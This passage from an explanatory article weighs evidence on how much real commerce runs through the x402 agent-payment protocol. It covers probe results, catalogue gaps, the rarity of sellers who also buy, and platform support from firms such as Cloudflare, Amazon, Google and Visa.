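The figure of 474 probably understates the number of working services. The test used a GET request, the kind a browser sends to open a page. Many services require input with the request, such as a question for an AI model or code to audit, and may reject a bare GET before requesting payment. The researchers also tried only one advertised address per host, and tried it only once.

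However, a demand for payment shows only that a host's payment system works. The researchers didn't buy anything, so they couldn't check whether the 474 hosts would have delivered.

### What the catalogue misses

The 624 listed addresses that had received payments were about 0.5% of the 116,781 recipients in Ling and colleagues' data. Many of the others are probably ordinary wallets, but some may belong to real businesses that didn't advertise or had already closed.

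Matching payments against the catalogue could also miss genuine sales made through marketplaces. Under version 2 of x402, a marketplace could list one address in the catalogue and have customers pay its vendors directly at other addresses.

The 811 addresses could represent more or fewer than 811 sellers, because a company can use several addresses and a platform can collect money for many small sellers at one.

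Counting only Base leaves out few of the listed sellers. Of the catalogue's 25,411 listings across all networks, 10,681 accepted payment on Solana, and all but 30 of those also accepted payment on Base. But the Base figures exclude sellers' income on Solana, so some may have earned more than the table shows.

### Few sellers appear to be buyers

If the "AI-to-AI commerce" that Jardine described were well developed, some agents would probably both buy and sell. For example, an agent that sells tour plans might buy rain readings from one service and road reports from another.

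Ling and colleagues found little of this on Base. They measured how often a payment in one direction is matched by a payment in the other, on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance and one means every payment relationship runs both ways. Base scored 0.025. They also found very few wallets connected by chains in which one seller buys from the next. About a fifth of payments went to addresses that never paid anyone through x402.

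This is little evidence about whether the sales are genuine, because ordinary shops don't usually buy from their customers either. The researchers make the same point about normal billing. But it is evidence against a dense network of agents trading with each other. Some chains of payments could still be hidden, since the tour planner might receive money in one wallet and pay the weather service from another.

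### Platforms that support x402

Sellers' own accounts would be better evidence of demand, but no seller or platform appears to have published its x402 revenue. Large companies have been more forthcoming about their support for the protocol, which FintecDaily summarised in October:

- Cloudflare has built x402 into Workers, its service for running customers' code, which makes it easier for a website to charge agents.
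- Amazon's AgentCore lets agents pay for data services, for tools that AI models can use and for work by other agents.
- Google has added x402 to AP2, its own protocol for agents' payments.
- Visa has announced support for x402 through its Trusted Agent Protocol.

Amazon's service is mainly for buyers, and offering it doesn't mean that Amazon accepts x402 for its own cloud services. OpenAI and Amazon have also published a technical guide to x402 payments. All of this makes the protocol easier to try but isn't evidence of how much anyone has sold.

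Membership in the x402 Foundation is even weaker evidence, because a company can support competing standards while it waits to see which one customers use. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) named Stripe as one of the three companies forming the foundation and reported that 20 more were joining, including Microsoft and American Express. It also described x402 as one of at least two competing standards, and Stripe had helped launch another, the Machine Payments Protocol.

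FintecDaily also reports about 69,000 active agents on Agentic.market, Coinbase's marketplace, though it considers most of them far from large-scale commercial use. Jin and colleagues put the number of x402 buyers on Base in the 30 days to 3 August at 16,892, roughly a quarter of that figure. The comparison is rough because several agents can share a wallet and some agents may only sell. Still, many of the 69,000 probably bought nothing through x402 on Base in a typical month.

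Some purchases by AI agents don't use x402. Hodge lists a separate standard from OpenAI and Stripe, ACP, that lets people buy from merchants during a conversation with an AI assistant. If someone orders a tyre that way, the sale could be real and involve an AI agent, but it wouldn't add to the 138.5 million payments or to any seller's income in Coinbase's catalogue.
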